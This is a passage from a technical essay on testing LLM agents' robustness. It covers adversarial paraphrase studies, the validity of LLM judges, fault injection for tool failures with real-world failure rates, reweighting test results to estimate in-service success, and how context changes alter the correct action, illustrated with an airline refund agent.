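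Free paraphrase has no fixed set of word positions to put bounds on. Jia and colleagues' set has a short list of words for each position in a sentence, and the number of positions never changes. The original cancellation request has 11 words and the harmless rewording has 17 in a different order, so substituting words at each position can't turn one into the other. A tester could prove something about a million collected paraphrases, but the proof wouldn't cover the next customer's wording. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work. They also didn't know whether the method could give useful bounds when a model writes a whole sentence, as in translation. An agent writes many sentences and tool calls, each of which depends on the last.

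### What people made of the altered sentences

By 2020, researchers had published many attacks that swapped synonyms until a classifier failed, often with success rates above 80%. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked whether the altered sentences still meant the same thing. They described four constraints that an attack might have to obey, depending on its purpose:

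- semantics, meaning that the text keeps its meaning;
- grammaticality, meaning that it gains no grammatical errors;
- overlap, meaning that its characters stay close to the original, as with a maximum edit distance;
- non-suspicion, meaning that a reader wouldn't suspect anyone had altered it.

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that were supposed to preserve meaning and grammar and to look natural. For each attack and dataset, ten paid raters read each of 100 successful examples beside its original. They rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that an acceptable change should average at least 4 (agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. One swap changed the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". The classifier's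 prediction changed from negative to positive, which counted as a successful attack. An automatic checker also found added grammatical errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required 0.98 between whole sentences, and rejected any swap that added a grammatical error. On three sets of reviews, the average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Attack success on BERT collapsed:

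| Dataset | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI, logical relations between sentences | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI, the same task on more varied text | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the apparent weakness therefore came from the loose limits. The limit on swapped words mattered most. On Yelp, removing that limit alone raised success back to 74.6%. Loose limits also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had reported higher success than GeneticAttack, but when both used the same limits, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

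These results don't show that BERT could handle paraphrases in general, because the stricter limits also exclude many rewordings that keep the meaning. Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would do against careful paraphrases of whole sentences. The human ratings weren't a firm standard either, since on average only about five of the ten raters chose the most common score for an example. The question put to raters also mattered, because people tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. A tester who shows raters the two refund requests should ask whether the customer wants the same thing in both.

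Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study with 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts. They used nine attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews. In the main part, each participant saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time in mixed order. The participant labelled each text positive or negative and guessed whether a computer had altered it.

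People gave the wrong label to 28.1% of the altered texts, but also to 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the errors. Results varied greatly by attack. For two of the nine, participants chose the right label only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance. They suspected alteration in 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals.

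The number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether people still gave the right label, which is further evidence against using edit distance as a bound. The number of changed words did affect how natural the text seemed and how clear its meaning was. Keeping the count low may therefore make sentences more natural without making more of them valid.

One of the nine attacks was the word-swap search that Jia and colleagues had used. Participants labelled 84.2% of its texts correctly, which was not significantly lower than for the originals. But when they compared its texts with the originals, they rated it only 2.67 out of 4 for preserving meaning, the best score of any attack. A good synonym list can thus preserve a coarse label such as "positive" while the rest of the meaning changes. A film review can still be favourable after losing an "only", but removing that word from the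 refund request would change what is being requested.

### Language models as writers and judges

Language models now write most test paraphrases and often check them too. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from popular benchmarks with changes ranging from typos to full paraphrases. It counts a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps everything needed to answer it. This test is much closer to what agent testers need than general similarity is, because it depends on the task.

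GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions after the four kinds of change most likely to do harm: typos, merged words, split words, and deleted stopwords (very common words such as "of" and "to"). It found that the change had damaged five of them, or about 0.2%. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time.

That rate comes from multiple-choice questions and may not hold for requests to an agent. Standard lists of stopwords include "only" and "if", so deleting stopwords could reduce the customer's second sentence to "Refund fare allows." An exam question usually contains enough other clues to remain answerable, but code contains fewer. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming tasks, models copied the stray spaces into their programs, which then wouldn't run. An agent could similarly copy a broken booking reference into a tool call. Whether that is the agent's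 mistake depends on whether it could have recovered the correct reference.

The check on full paraphrases was weaker. GPT-4o wrote them, and GPT-4o and three experts scored their quality from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's score matched the experts' rounded average 83% of the time. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.678, which Romanou and colleagues call substantial. But the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.447, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

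The correlation may be low partly because the experts' scores varied little, with about 98% of them at 4 or 5. High agreement is also easy to reach on such data, since a judge that approved everything would nearly always agree with the experts but never catch a bad paraphrase. A more useful measure would be the share of bad paraphrases the judge rejects. A tester can measure this by planting some, including requests with a missing condition.

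Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, restricted the kind of change instead of measuring its size. They told language models to change only the prepositions, swap in synonyms, switch between active and passive voice, write more formally, or use African American English. Annotators then checked 4,452 of the results to see whether each followed the instruction, kept the meaning, and sounded like something a person would write.

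Chataigner and colleagues then used an automatic filter to try to reproduce the annotators' decisions. Among the rewrites that the filter accepted, the annotators had also accepted 92.6% of the formal ones but only 42.6% of those that changed the voice. Among other mistakes, the models sometimes deleted relevant content when they changed the voice, so a refund condition could be lost this way. When no paraphrase passed the filter, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence. This avoids testing on bad text, but it understates the model's sensitivity because part of the "paraphrased" set is unchanged.

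The five kinds of change are based on linguistic research because privacy rules make real users' messages hard to obtain. That research is good evidence that people write in these ways, but it doesn't show how often an airline's customers do. Romanou and colleagues raise a related worry that machine-written paraphrases may be easier for models because they standardise the language. In their tests, the most harmful of three paraphrasing styles lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 percentage points and GPT-5's by 5.7. Among word-level changes, such as typos or extra spaces, the most harmful lowered the two models' scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively.

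### Is the sensitivity real?

A drop in score after rewording might also come from the grader. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from this source. A model may give the right answer in a form that a simple grading program doesn't recognise, and rewording the prompt changes that form. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared the usual automatic scores with a language model's judgements of whether each answer was correct.

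On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the usual method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. Under that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the usual scoring program could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed, and sensitivity to the template was low under both.

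This is strong evidence that a crude grader can make a model look sensitive to phrasing when it isn't, but weaker evidence that models give the same answer however people phrase the question. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was always right or always wrong. For the other 27%, whether it was right depended on the template, and that share rose to 48% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest benchmark.

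Average accuracy can hide such changes because gains and losses offset each other. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two templates, as many as 40 answers may have switched between right and wrong. This may not matter to someone ranking models, but it matters to a customer who needs one cancellation handled correctly.

The templates also changed only the instructions and the answer format, not the question. A customer who rewords a request changes the task description, which is a harder test. Hua and colleagues' objection also partly applies to *Brittlebench*. Its program reads the answer from a marked place in the output, so a correct answer elsewhere gets no credit. This could explain some of GPT-5's loss.

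Paraphrasing is less of a problem for agent benchmarks that inspect a database, since a booking is either cancelled or not. But these checks can still depend on exact wording. In a sample task from *ReliabilityBench*, the calendar must end up with a meeting called "Review". If a tester changed that word to "Assessment" in the request, an agent that followed the request correctly would name the meeting "Assessment" and fail.

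### Comparing outcomes instead of sentences

Because the outcome matters most, a tester can define equivalence by outcome instead of measuring sentences. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a way to check software when nobody knows the right output in advance. Someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1.3, but knows that it must equal the sine of π − 1.3. If the program gives two different answers, it has a fault. The rule connecting the two cases is called a metamorphic relation.

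Gupta adapted this to agents in *ReliabilityBench*. The tester changes the task description and states how the final state should be related to the one from the original task. Usually the verifier $v$, which compares the final state with the initial state $S_0$, should give the same verdict on both runs:

$$v(S_f, S_0) = v(S'_f, S_0)$$

Here $S_f$ is the final state after the original request and $S'_f$ is the final state after the reworded one. The agent may call different tools, in a different order, and write a different reply. Two sentences can be equivalent with hardly a word in common, but changing even one word can also break equivalence.

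The tester still has to work out the right outcome for each request beforehand and check that the two match. The agent's behaviour can't show whether they match, because an agent that never asks questions may end in the same state after both versions of the airline request.

It helps to compare the correct outcomes of the original and the rewording from several starting states. If the fare is fully refundable, "refund it only if my fare allows" and "refund it" have the same correct outcome, so a test that used only refundable fares would treat them as equivalent. On a basic fare, the correct outcomes differ. A tester can write out the correct outcome for a refundable fare, a basic fare and a fare with a cancellation fee, and accept a rewording only if it matches the original in all three. This doesn't cover every situation, but it checks the condition that a similarity score would miss.

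### An epsilon that isn't a distance

*ReliabilityBench* also assigns each set of perturbations a level, $\varepsilon$, the letter that image researchers use for the radius of a norm ball. Gupta defines it as

$$\varepsilon = \sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{edit type } i \text{ applied}]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the tester used that type of edit and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of that type. So $\varepsilon$ is a weighted count of edit types and doesn't measure how much a request's meaning has changed. A paraphrase has the same $\varepsilon$ whether it keeps or loses the refund condition. A request with new synonyms, a new date format and reordered sentences could have a higher $\varepsilon$ than that paraphrase and still mean exactly what it did before.

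The levels also mix perturbations that test different abilities. In the experiments, the light level (0.1) included synonyms, date formats and reordering, and the medium level (0.2) added paraphrases, irrelevant information and mid-task corrections. But Gupta's formal definition places paraphrases and corrections at 0.3, so a reader can't tell from the level alone what an agent faced. A customer might realistically write "Cancel my Oslo flight. Sorry, I mean the Bergen one", but this isn't a paraphrase of "Cancel my Bergen flight" because the agent has to discard an instruction. If it acts before it reaches the correction, it may cancel the wrong trip.

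Gupta then combines everything into a single number, the "surface volume". This is the probability that all $k$ repeated runs succeed, integrated over $k$, the perturbation level and the tool-fault level, with both levels running from 0 to 1. The weight of each result in the integral depends on the spacing between levels, which comes from the labels. Suppose two agents have the success rates below. Joining each agent's three points with straight lines and averaging the height from $\varepsilon = 0$ to $0.2$ gives a one-dimensional version of the volume.

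| | Unperturbed | Light | Medium | Average if light is 0.1 | Average if light is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 98% | 92% | 80% | 90.5% | 88.25% |
| Agent B | 98% | 88% | 86% | 90.0% | 88.5% |

Gupta reports volumes of 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion. ReAct is an agent design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. Relabelling the light level reverses this ranking, although neither agent behaves any differently. ReAct also scored higher at both the unperturbed and the medium level, so only the size of its lead depends on the volume.

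The plain success rates are easier to interpret. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agents succeeded in 155 of 160 episodes (96.9%) on unperturbed requests and 141 of 160 (88.1%) on requests reworded at the medium level. Each set of 160 came from running two agent designs twice on 20 tasks, both with and without injected tool faults. Because half the episodes at every level included tool faults, even the 96.9% is not a fault-free baseline.

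If all the episodes were independent, the 8.8-point drop would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 14 points. But each of the 20 tasks accounts for eight episodes per level, so two tasks that became invalid when reworded could produce all 14 extra failures. Gupta reports no human check of the reworded requests, so the drop could reflect trouble with paraphrases, trouble with corrections, or a few faulty tasks. To tell these apart, a tester would need to publish the reworded requests and score each type of edit separately.

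## Which tool failures are realistic, and how often should a test inject them?

Fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool fail or return bad data during a test, requires at least six decisions. A tester who attacks an image classifier makes only two, choosing a norm and a limit on the size of the change.

| Setting | Two choices for the airline agent | Why the choice matters |
|---|---|---|
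| Type of fault | An error message, or an old copy of the booking | The agent can read an error message but has to notice old data |
| Rate | 1% of calls fail, or 20% | The rate determines how many tasks contain a fault |
| Position | The booking lookup fails, or the refund | Repeating a lookup is harmless, but repeating a refund may pay twice |
| Duration | One call fails, or every call to that tool | Trying again only helps with short faults |
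| Correlation | Tools fail independently, or together | A backup tool only helps if it still works |
| Warning | The agent's instructions mention tool failures, or don't | A warned agent may check results more carefully |

Testers can further divide tool failures by what triggers them. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), a fault can depend on which tool the agent calls, how many calls it has made, what arguments it passes, or a random draw. A single fault level, like the one in Gupta's *ReliabilityBench*, can't specify all of these conditions.

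### The timeout that hides a completed cancellation

When the airline's cancellation tool times out, the agent can't tell from the error message whether the cancellation went through, as Li's paired faults illustrate. The result of the agent's next step depends on whether it did.

| What the agent does next | If the cancellation never ran | If it ran and the reply got lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the same call again | The booking is cancelled | The booking stays cancelled, but a "no active booking" error may confuse the agent |
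| Tells the customer it failed | The booking is still open | The database is right and the customer is misinformed |
| Looks up the booking first | The agent sees an open booking and tries again | The agent sees a cancelled booking and says so |

Repeating a cancellation does little harm because a booking can only be cancelled once. But if the fare had allowed a refund and the refund tool had timed out after issuing it, an agent that tried again could have paid the customer twice.

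Many fault injectors never create this situation. The six explicit failures in *Bench2Robust* stop the call from running, so the booking is always still there. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also return a prepared error instead of running the call. When such a fault is brief, an agent that blindly retries does as well as one that first checks whether the call went through. Suppose one refund timeout in ten hides a completed payment. An agent that always retries would then pay twice after 10% of timeouts, but a test that only blocks calls would record no double payments.

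The injector needs only a small change so that it runs the call and then discards the reply, but the simulated service has to keep state between calls. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) lists stateful side effects among the features of live services that its own local tools lack. A tester should use both versions of the timeout, because when the cancellation has already gone through, an agent that gives up after any error still leaves the database in the right state.

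### Errors that look like answers

Timeouts, server errors and rate limits (a service refusing further requests for a while) are explicit errors, because the agent can see that something failed. A silent error is a result with the right format but the wrong content. For example, a booking record might be a stored copy from before the customer changed fares, a list of bookings might stop after the first page, or a fare might belong to another passenger. Ordinary software also produces silent errors. For example, the program that runs *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office email tasks, cuts tool results off at 8,000 characters.

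Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark called ToolMaze to compare explicit and silent errors, each in a brief and a permanent form. It has 400 tasks, which use 270 simulated tools. A brief fault affects only the first call to a tool and a permanent one affects every call. Each fault sits at a tool chosen in advance, so every model gets the same bad response. Many tasks offer a substitute tool, and where there is none, the right response to a permanent fault is to stop. Across nine models, the agents recovered from the faults they met at these average rates:

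| | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent error | 27.7% | 17.6% |

These figures come from runs in which the instructions warned that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks when nothing went wrong. With a brief explicit error, it completed 75.5% if warned and 49.0% if not. With a brief silent error, it completed 27.8% if warned and 5.8% if not. A tester should use the instructions that the deployed agent will have, because adding a warning only for the test makes the agent look better than it will be in service.

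The wording of an error also affects how well agents recover. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) added a layer that gives the agent guidance along with the error. This raised the pass rate of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 3% to 43% on ToolMaze's brief explicit errors.

How long a silent error lasts determines whether checking works. A second call exposes the problem if only the first returns bad data, but it confirms the wrong answer if the fault lasts longer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) changed one line of ToolMaze's injector to make a silent fault last for two calls. In the main setting of *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a tool attaches a plausible sales figure to the wrong store, but the agent can find the error by reading the source table, which still has the correct figure. The paper also tests checks that are themselves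 corrupted.

Two studies of wrong tool results reached very different figures, perhaps partly because the errors lasted for different lengths of time. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took runs in which an agent had answered a question correctly, replaced one important tool result, and left the results of all later calls unaltered. The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that were judged. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, prepared one plausible wrong answer for each search question and wrote it into the search results, so searching again would tend to confirm it. The 14 models they tested repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the gap can't be attributed to duration alone.

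Yang and colleagues ran similar tests with two other tools, a second language model that summarised documents and a code executor that runs programs the agent writes. They also measured how often a bad result overrode an answer that the model got right without the tool, to separate misplaced trust in the tool from ignorance.

| Tool | Repeated the wrong content | Gave up a correct answer for it |
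|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summariser | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of this trust in search results is reasonable. When asked who is chancellor of Germany, models were given the wrong answer Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. A model can't easily tell whether its memory or the search result is out of date, and in real use the search result is usually newer. But models still gave up correct answers more than half the time on facts that never change. Without the corrupted results, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading them.

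The faults injected into the three tools also aren't equally realistic. Search engines return outdated pages every day. In the code test, Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided every printed number by a random factor between 1.01 and 2, and flipped the sign in half the problems. A working code executor doesn't corrupt output this way. When a program prints a wrong number, the cause is usually a mistake in the program, which the agent can reread. The result still shows that models don't check arithmetic they could have done themselves, but an operator shouldn't expect to see this fault.

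### What a bug report can prove

*AgentRobustBench*, by Zhou and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to tie perturbations to real failures. It sorts 22 types of perturbation into four groups, named after the parts of a standard mathematical model of decision-making. The team applied these to 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks and tested 21 models. Most were open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and one was OpenAI's o4-mini.

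| Group | Types | What changes | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typing errors in the request, or paraphrases of the request or tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
| Action | 6 | An extra tool with the same name or a similar purpose | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | 6 | Misleading tool names, or notes about cost and speed | About 40 points |
| Transition | 6 | The first tool call returns an error | About 30 points |

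The six transition faults are a timeout, a rate limit, rejected credentials, a server error, an unreadable response, and a response with the wrong fields. Every transition test injects one of them into the first call, then gives the model one more turn. The model earns full credit if it repeats the correct call and nothing if it gives up or makes a wrong call. Fixing the fault's position lets Zhou and colleagues compare error types fairly, but it leaves out faults that occur partway through a task.

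The scoring also assumes that every fault disappears after one call. That is reasonable for a server error, but one of the injected errors is for invalid or expired credentials, and retrying with the same credentials would normally fail. A model that tells the user about this error scores zero, even though telling the user is sensible.

Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on perturbed examples from the other three groups, deliberately leaving out transition faults. Compared with a model that had the same training on clean examples, its drop on transition faults was 23.1 points instead of 31.5, about 27% smaller, and its drop on misleading tool information was 33.1 instead of 45.0. Failed transition runs in which the model made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while those with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the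 model had learned to keep trying. Retrying is always the right policy in this test, but it could cost the airline money when the reply to a refund request is lost.

Each of the 22 types has a source, either a published study or a GitHub bug report. Zhou and colleagues reread every report they cited and replaced two that didn't fit. They consider the evidence direct for 18 types and weaker for the other four. Even direct evidence can differ from what the test simulates. The report cited for the timeout describes agents that hung forever because a popular framework set no time limit by default, whereas in the test the agent gets a clear message that the time limit has passed.

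A bug report, like the real-world examples behind Gupta's tool faults, shows that a failure can happen but not how often. The bug may have affected one user or thousands, and it may have been fixed since. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) sorted bug reports about MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and put 63 of them under calling and running tools, but that count can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many calls succeeded. People are also more likely to report failures they notice, so silent errors are probably underrepresented.

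Like Hendrycks and Dietterich's equal weights, the overall score in *AgentRobustBench* doesn't reflect how often each problem occurs. It counts typing errors about as much as expired credentials, although in most services customers mistype far more often than credentials expire.

### How rates add up over a task

If each call fails independently with probability $r$, a task with $n$ calls meets at least one fault with probability

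$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If each tool call has an independent 20% chance of a fault, a 5-call task has a 67% chance of at least one fault, and a 20-call task has a 99% chance. At 1% per call, the chances are 5% and 18%. Two benchmarks with the same per-call rate can therefore be very different tests if their tasks differ in length.

The 20% figure has a precedent in *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026), which sets each tool's base success rate to 0.8. It contains 5,040 tasks generated from 30 simulated APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another) and allows ten turns per task. Models that received only the task averaged 51.4%, and adding a workflow calculated to maximise expected success despite the failures raised this to 62.1%. Compared with the best workflow, deliberately flawed instructions, such as those with steps in the wrong order, lowered GPT-4o-mini's score only from 67.7%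 to 62.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 60.1% to 20.0%.

A high failure rate combined with a turn limit can make tasks unsolvable. Suppose an agent can make one call per turn and needs eight successful calls. If 20% of calls fail, ten turns won't be enough 32% of the time, however well the agent behaves. At 1%, this happens about 0.01% of the time. *Bench2Robust* injects random faults into 40% of calls, but allows at most two in a row on the same tool. A third attempt therefore always gets past the random faults, which makes the test lenient on agents that keep retrying.

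### What measured failure rates look like

Published measurements of tool failures come from very different settings. Uptrends' *The State of API Reliability 2025* (2025) used 2 billion automated checks on live APIs at more than 400 companies. *RECEIPT* (2026) examined the logs of six developers who work with coding agents and counted terminal commands that timed out. *Springdrift* (2026) recorded the tool calls of a single deployed system over 19 days. Pipeworx's *How we cut our MCP gateway's error rate from 28% to 7%* is a small company's account of one week of calls through software that connects agents to 295 data sources. *EmailBench* reports failures in benchmark runs by several models.

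| Source | What counts as a failure | Rate per call | 5-call task meets a fault | 20-call task meets a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RECEIPT* | Terminal command hits a time limit | 0.15% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Uptrends | API is down, early 2025 | 0.54% | 3% | 10% |
| *EmailBench* | Tool reports an error, by model | 0.3% to 5.9% | 1% to 26% | 6% to 70% |
| *Springdrift* | Tool call fails | 3.6% | 17% | 52% |
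| Pipeworx, after repairs | Tool call fails | 6.9% | 30% | 76% |
| Pipeworx, before repairs | Tool call fails | 27.6% | 80% | Over 99% |
| Ao and colleagues | Injected fault | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| *Bench2Robust* | Injected fault | 40% | 92% | Over 99% |

The last two columns treat failures as independent. The *RECEIPT* rate is low partly because it counts only timeouts. A third of those 81 timeouts were loops the agent had written to wait for something. The second Pipeworx figure comes from only seven errors in 101 calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

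Much of the variation comes from the agents. In *EmailBench*, failure rates differed about twentyfold between models working on the same kind of tasks. Many of Pipeworx's errors came from agents that left out a required argument, looked up "electromagnetic induction" in a dictionary of single words, or asked a US weather service about Tokyo. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking work, terminal commands, which the models write themselves, failed 11.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% for file operations.

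Injecting faults at that 11% rate would count these mistakes twice, because the agent will still make its own during the test. The injection rate should cover only failures that would also occur on a correct call. Uptime checks come closest to measuring this, because they send well-formed requests, and they suggest a rate nearer to 0.5% than to 20%. Downtime varies widely by industry, though. Uptrends found 1.85% downtime among energy and utility companies, more than three times the overall figure.

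Realistic failure rates also depend on where the tools come from. When *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet for MCP servers, 193 of 464 had disappeared from the results three days later. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), the largest effort to run published MCP servers got 37,288 of 64,611 working, and only after automated repairs. If an agent picks tools from a public list, many are likely to be unavailable, but these figures don't apply to the airline's own booking system.

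Failure rates also change quickly. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports errors in 5% of calls to language models in February 2026 and 2% in March. Language models aren't tools in the sense used here, but they run on similar infrastructure. Rate limits caused 60% of the errors in February and almost a third in March, so rate-limit errors fell from about 3% of all calls to about 0.6%.

Real outages also violate the assumption that calls fail independently. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) analysed the public status pages of 215 services and found that the median incident lasted about 90 minutes. Suppose an API is down 0.54% of the time, always for 90 minutes. A 20-call task that takes ten minutes would then run into an outage only about 0.6% of the time, instead of the 10% in the table. But an agent that did run into one could retry for the whole task without success,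 and its backup might be down too. One fault at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 spread to 141 services. Uptrends reports much shorter incidents, more than half of them under five minutes, perhaps because companies don't post brief problems on their status pages. A tester should therefore include some runs in which a tool stays down throughout and some in which several tools fail together.

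None of these sources gives a rate for silent errors, because logs record them as successes. An airline could estimate its own rate by checking a random sample of tool results against the reservation database. If it checked 300 results and found none wrong, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. But at a 1% rate, a 20-call task would have an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong result, so the airline would need a larger sample to rule out a serious problem.

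Explicit errors may cause fewer task failures than you would expect from how often they occur. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar rates of API errors in Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful and failed attempts at tasks on a business software platform. This suggests that the agent usually recovered from these errors and failed for other reasons.

### Testing at a high rate and correcting for it

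Chaos engineering, which predates language agents, is the practice of breaking parts of a running system to see whether the rest keeps working. Netflix made it well known by deliberately shutting down its own servers. One of its principles is to vary real-world events, prioritising those with high potential impact or high estimated frequency. For the airline, a tester would include brief outages of the booking lookup because they are frequent, and the lost refund reply because of its impact, even if it happens only once a month. The principle helps a tester choose which faults to include, but not decide how much weight to give each in an average.

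Testers have good reason to inject faults far more often than they occur. Suppose a fault appears in one task out of 100 and the agent recovers 60% of the time. A thousand realistic runs would contain about ten faults, enough to estimate the recovery rate only to within about 30 percentage points. Getting within 5 points takes about 400 runs with the fault, which would require 40,000 realistic runs if the tester didn't inject it.

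Some recovery code may never run at realistic failure rates. *Managing Iterative Hybrid Quantum-Classical Optimization as a First-Class Scientific Workflow* (2026) describes a scientific computing system (not a language agent) that logged 4,736 failed or timed-out jobs in production. Other safeguards handled every failure before the system needed to reschedule a job, so its developers had to inject failures at higher rates to test rescheduling.

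What such a test measures is success given that a fault has occurred. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports its results by fault type in this way, using only runs that contained an injected fault. To predict success in service, a tester can combine this figure with the clean score. If a share $q$ of real tasks meets the fault, then

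$$s_{\text{field}} = (1-q)\,s_{\text{clean}} + q\,s_{\text{fault}}$$

The share of tasks with faults can change which model ranks higher. In *AgentRobustBench*, the model LoopTool-32B scored 77.9% on clean tasks and 38.3% when the first call failed, while MUA-RL-32B scored 68.3% and 46.5%. MUA-RL-32B was therefore 8 points ahead on the faulty tasks. If 3% of all tasks had such a fault, LoopTool-32B would lead by 76.7% to 67.6%, and it would stay ahead as long as fewer than about 54% of tasks had one. This crossover is approximate because each score has a sampling error of several points, but any plausible rate in real use is far below it.

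When a test draws faults separately for each call, some runs contain several faults. The tester can then group runs by the number of faults and reweight each group. The success rates below are invented and assume a task with five calls.

| Faults in the run | Success rate | Share of runs at 20% per call | Share of runs at 1% per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 32.8% | 95.1% |
| One | 85% | 41.0% | 4.8% |
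| Two | 55% | 20.5% | 0.1% |
| Three or more | 30% | 5.8% | Under 0.01% |
| **Overall success** | | **79.9%** | **97.3%** |

The same agent scores 79.9% in the test and would score 97.3% in service. The table also shows that about a quarter of the test runs had two or more faults. Those runs were wasted effort because they hardly affect the estimate for a 1% fault rate. It would have been better to inject exactly one fault into each faulty run, at varying positions.

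Reweighting assumes that the injected fault affects the agent as the real one would. It can correct for how often a fault occurs, but not for how long it lasts or when in the task it happens, and it can't estimate the effect of a fault the test never included. For example, reweighting results from tests that block the call can't show how the agent behaves when the call goes through but the reply is lost.

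The agent must also respond to a fault in the same way whether faults are common or rare. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that errors stay in the agent's context and make its later decisions worse. An agent that has met three faults may therefore handle the fourth worse, or it may have become more careful and handle it better. Limiting each run to one fault avoids most of this problem.

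Finally, the formula assumes that faults are equally likely on easy and hard tasks. Real rate limits are more likely to affect an agent that makes many calls, often because the task is hard or something has already gone wrong. Datadog describes how retries can add to the load and turn a brief limit into a lasting failure. If faults are more common on difficult tasks, a recovery rate measured on randomly chosen tasks will be too high. A similar bias can arise within the test, because an agent that struggles makes more calls and so encounters more faults. The tester can avoid this by deciding before each run which calls will fail and grouping the results by that plan.

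An operator's own logs are the best source for $q$, and the rates in them will differ from the tester's guess. If a benchmark publishes the clean score and a separate score for each fault, every operator can combine those scores using their own rates.

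## When does a change of context turn the task into a different one?

The length of an edit to an agent's context is a poor guide to whether the edit changes the right action. If a tester adds the eight words "Basic fares are now refundable for 30 days" to the airline's policy, a refund becomes correct for the customer who booked three weeks ago. Adding forty pages of the same customer's old messages about lost luggage would not change the right action.

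The right action can change even when the text the agent sees stays the same. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tests agents that inherit one-line memories, each taken from an archived record. In one version of a task the record still holds, and in the other a newer record has withdrawn it. The memory line is identical in both versions, so any measure of the distance between the two lines is zero. The agent can make only a limited number of checks, and it learns about the newer record only if one of them reaches it.

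A tester therefore has to sort changes of context by what they do to the correct outcome.

| Effect on the correct outcome | Airline example | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | A finished chat about luggage comes before the request, or the booking record lists its fields in a new order | The original answer key |
| A different action is correct | A new policy allows refunds on basic fares for 30 days | A new answer key |
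| The agent should ask first | The customer has two bookings and doesn't identify which one to cancel | A simulated customer who can answer |

### Irrelevant history

Text that doesn't affect the right answer can still do a lot of damage. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran tasks from 11 datasets in four ways: clean, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", which is a misleading text that a language model wrote for that particular question. Two of the datasets were the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Two models from 2025 scored as follows:

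| Model and tasks | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, retail | 74.8% | 70.4% | 40.0% | 25.2% |
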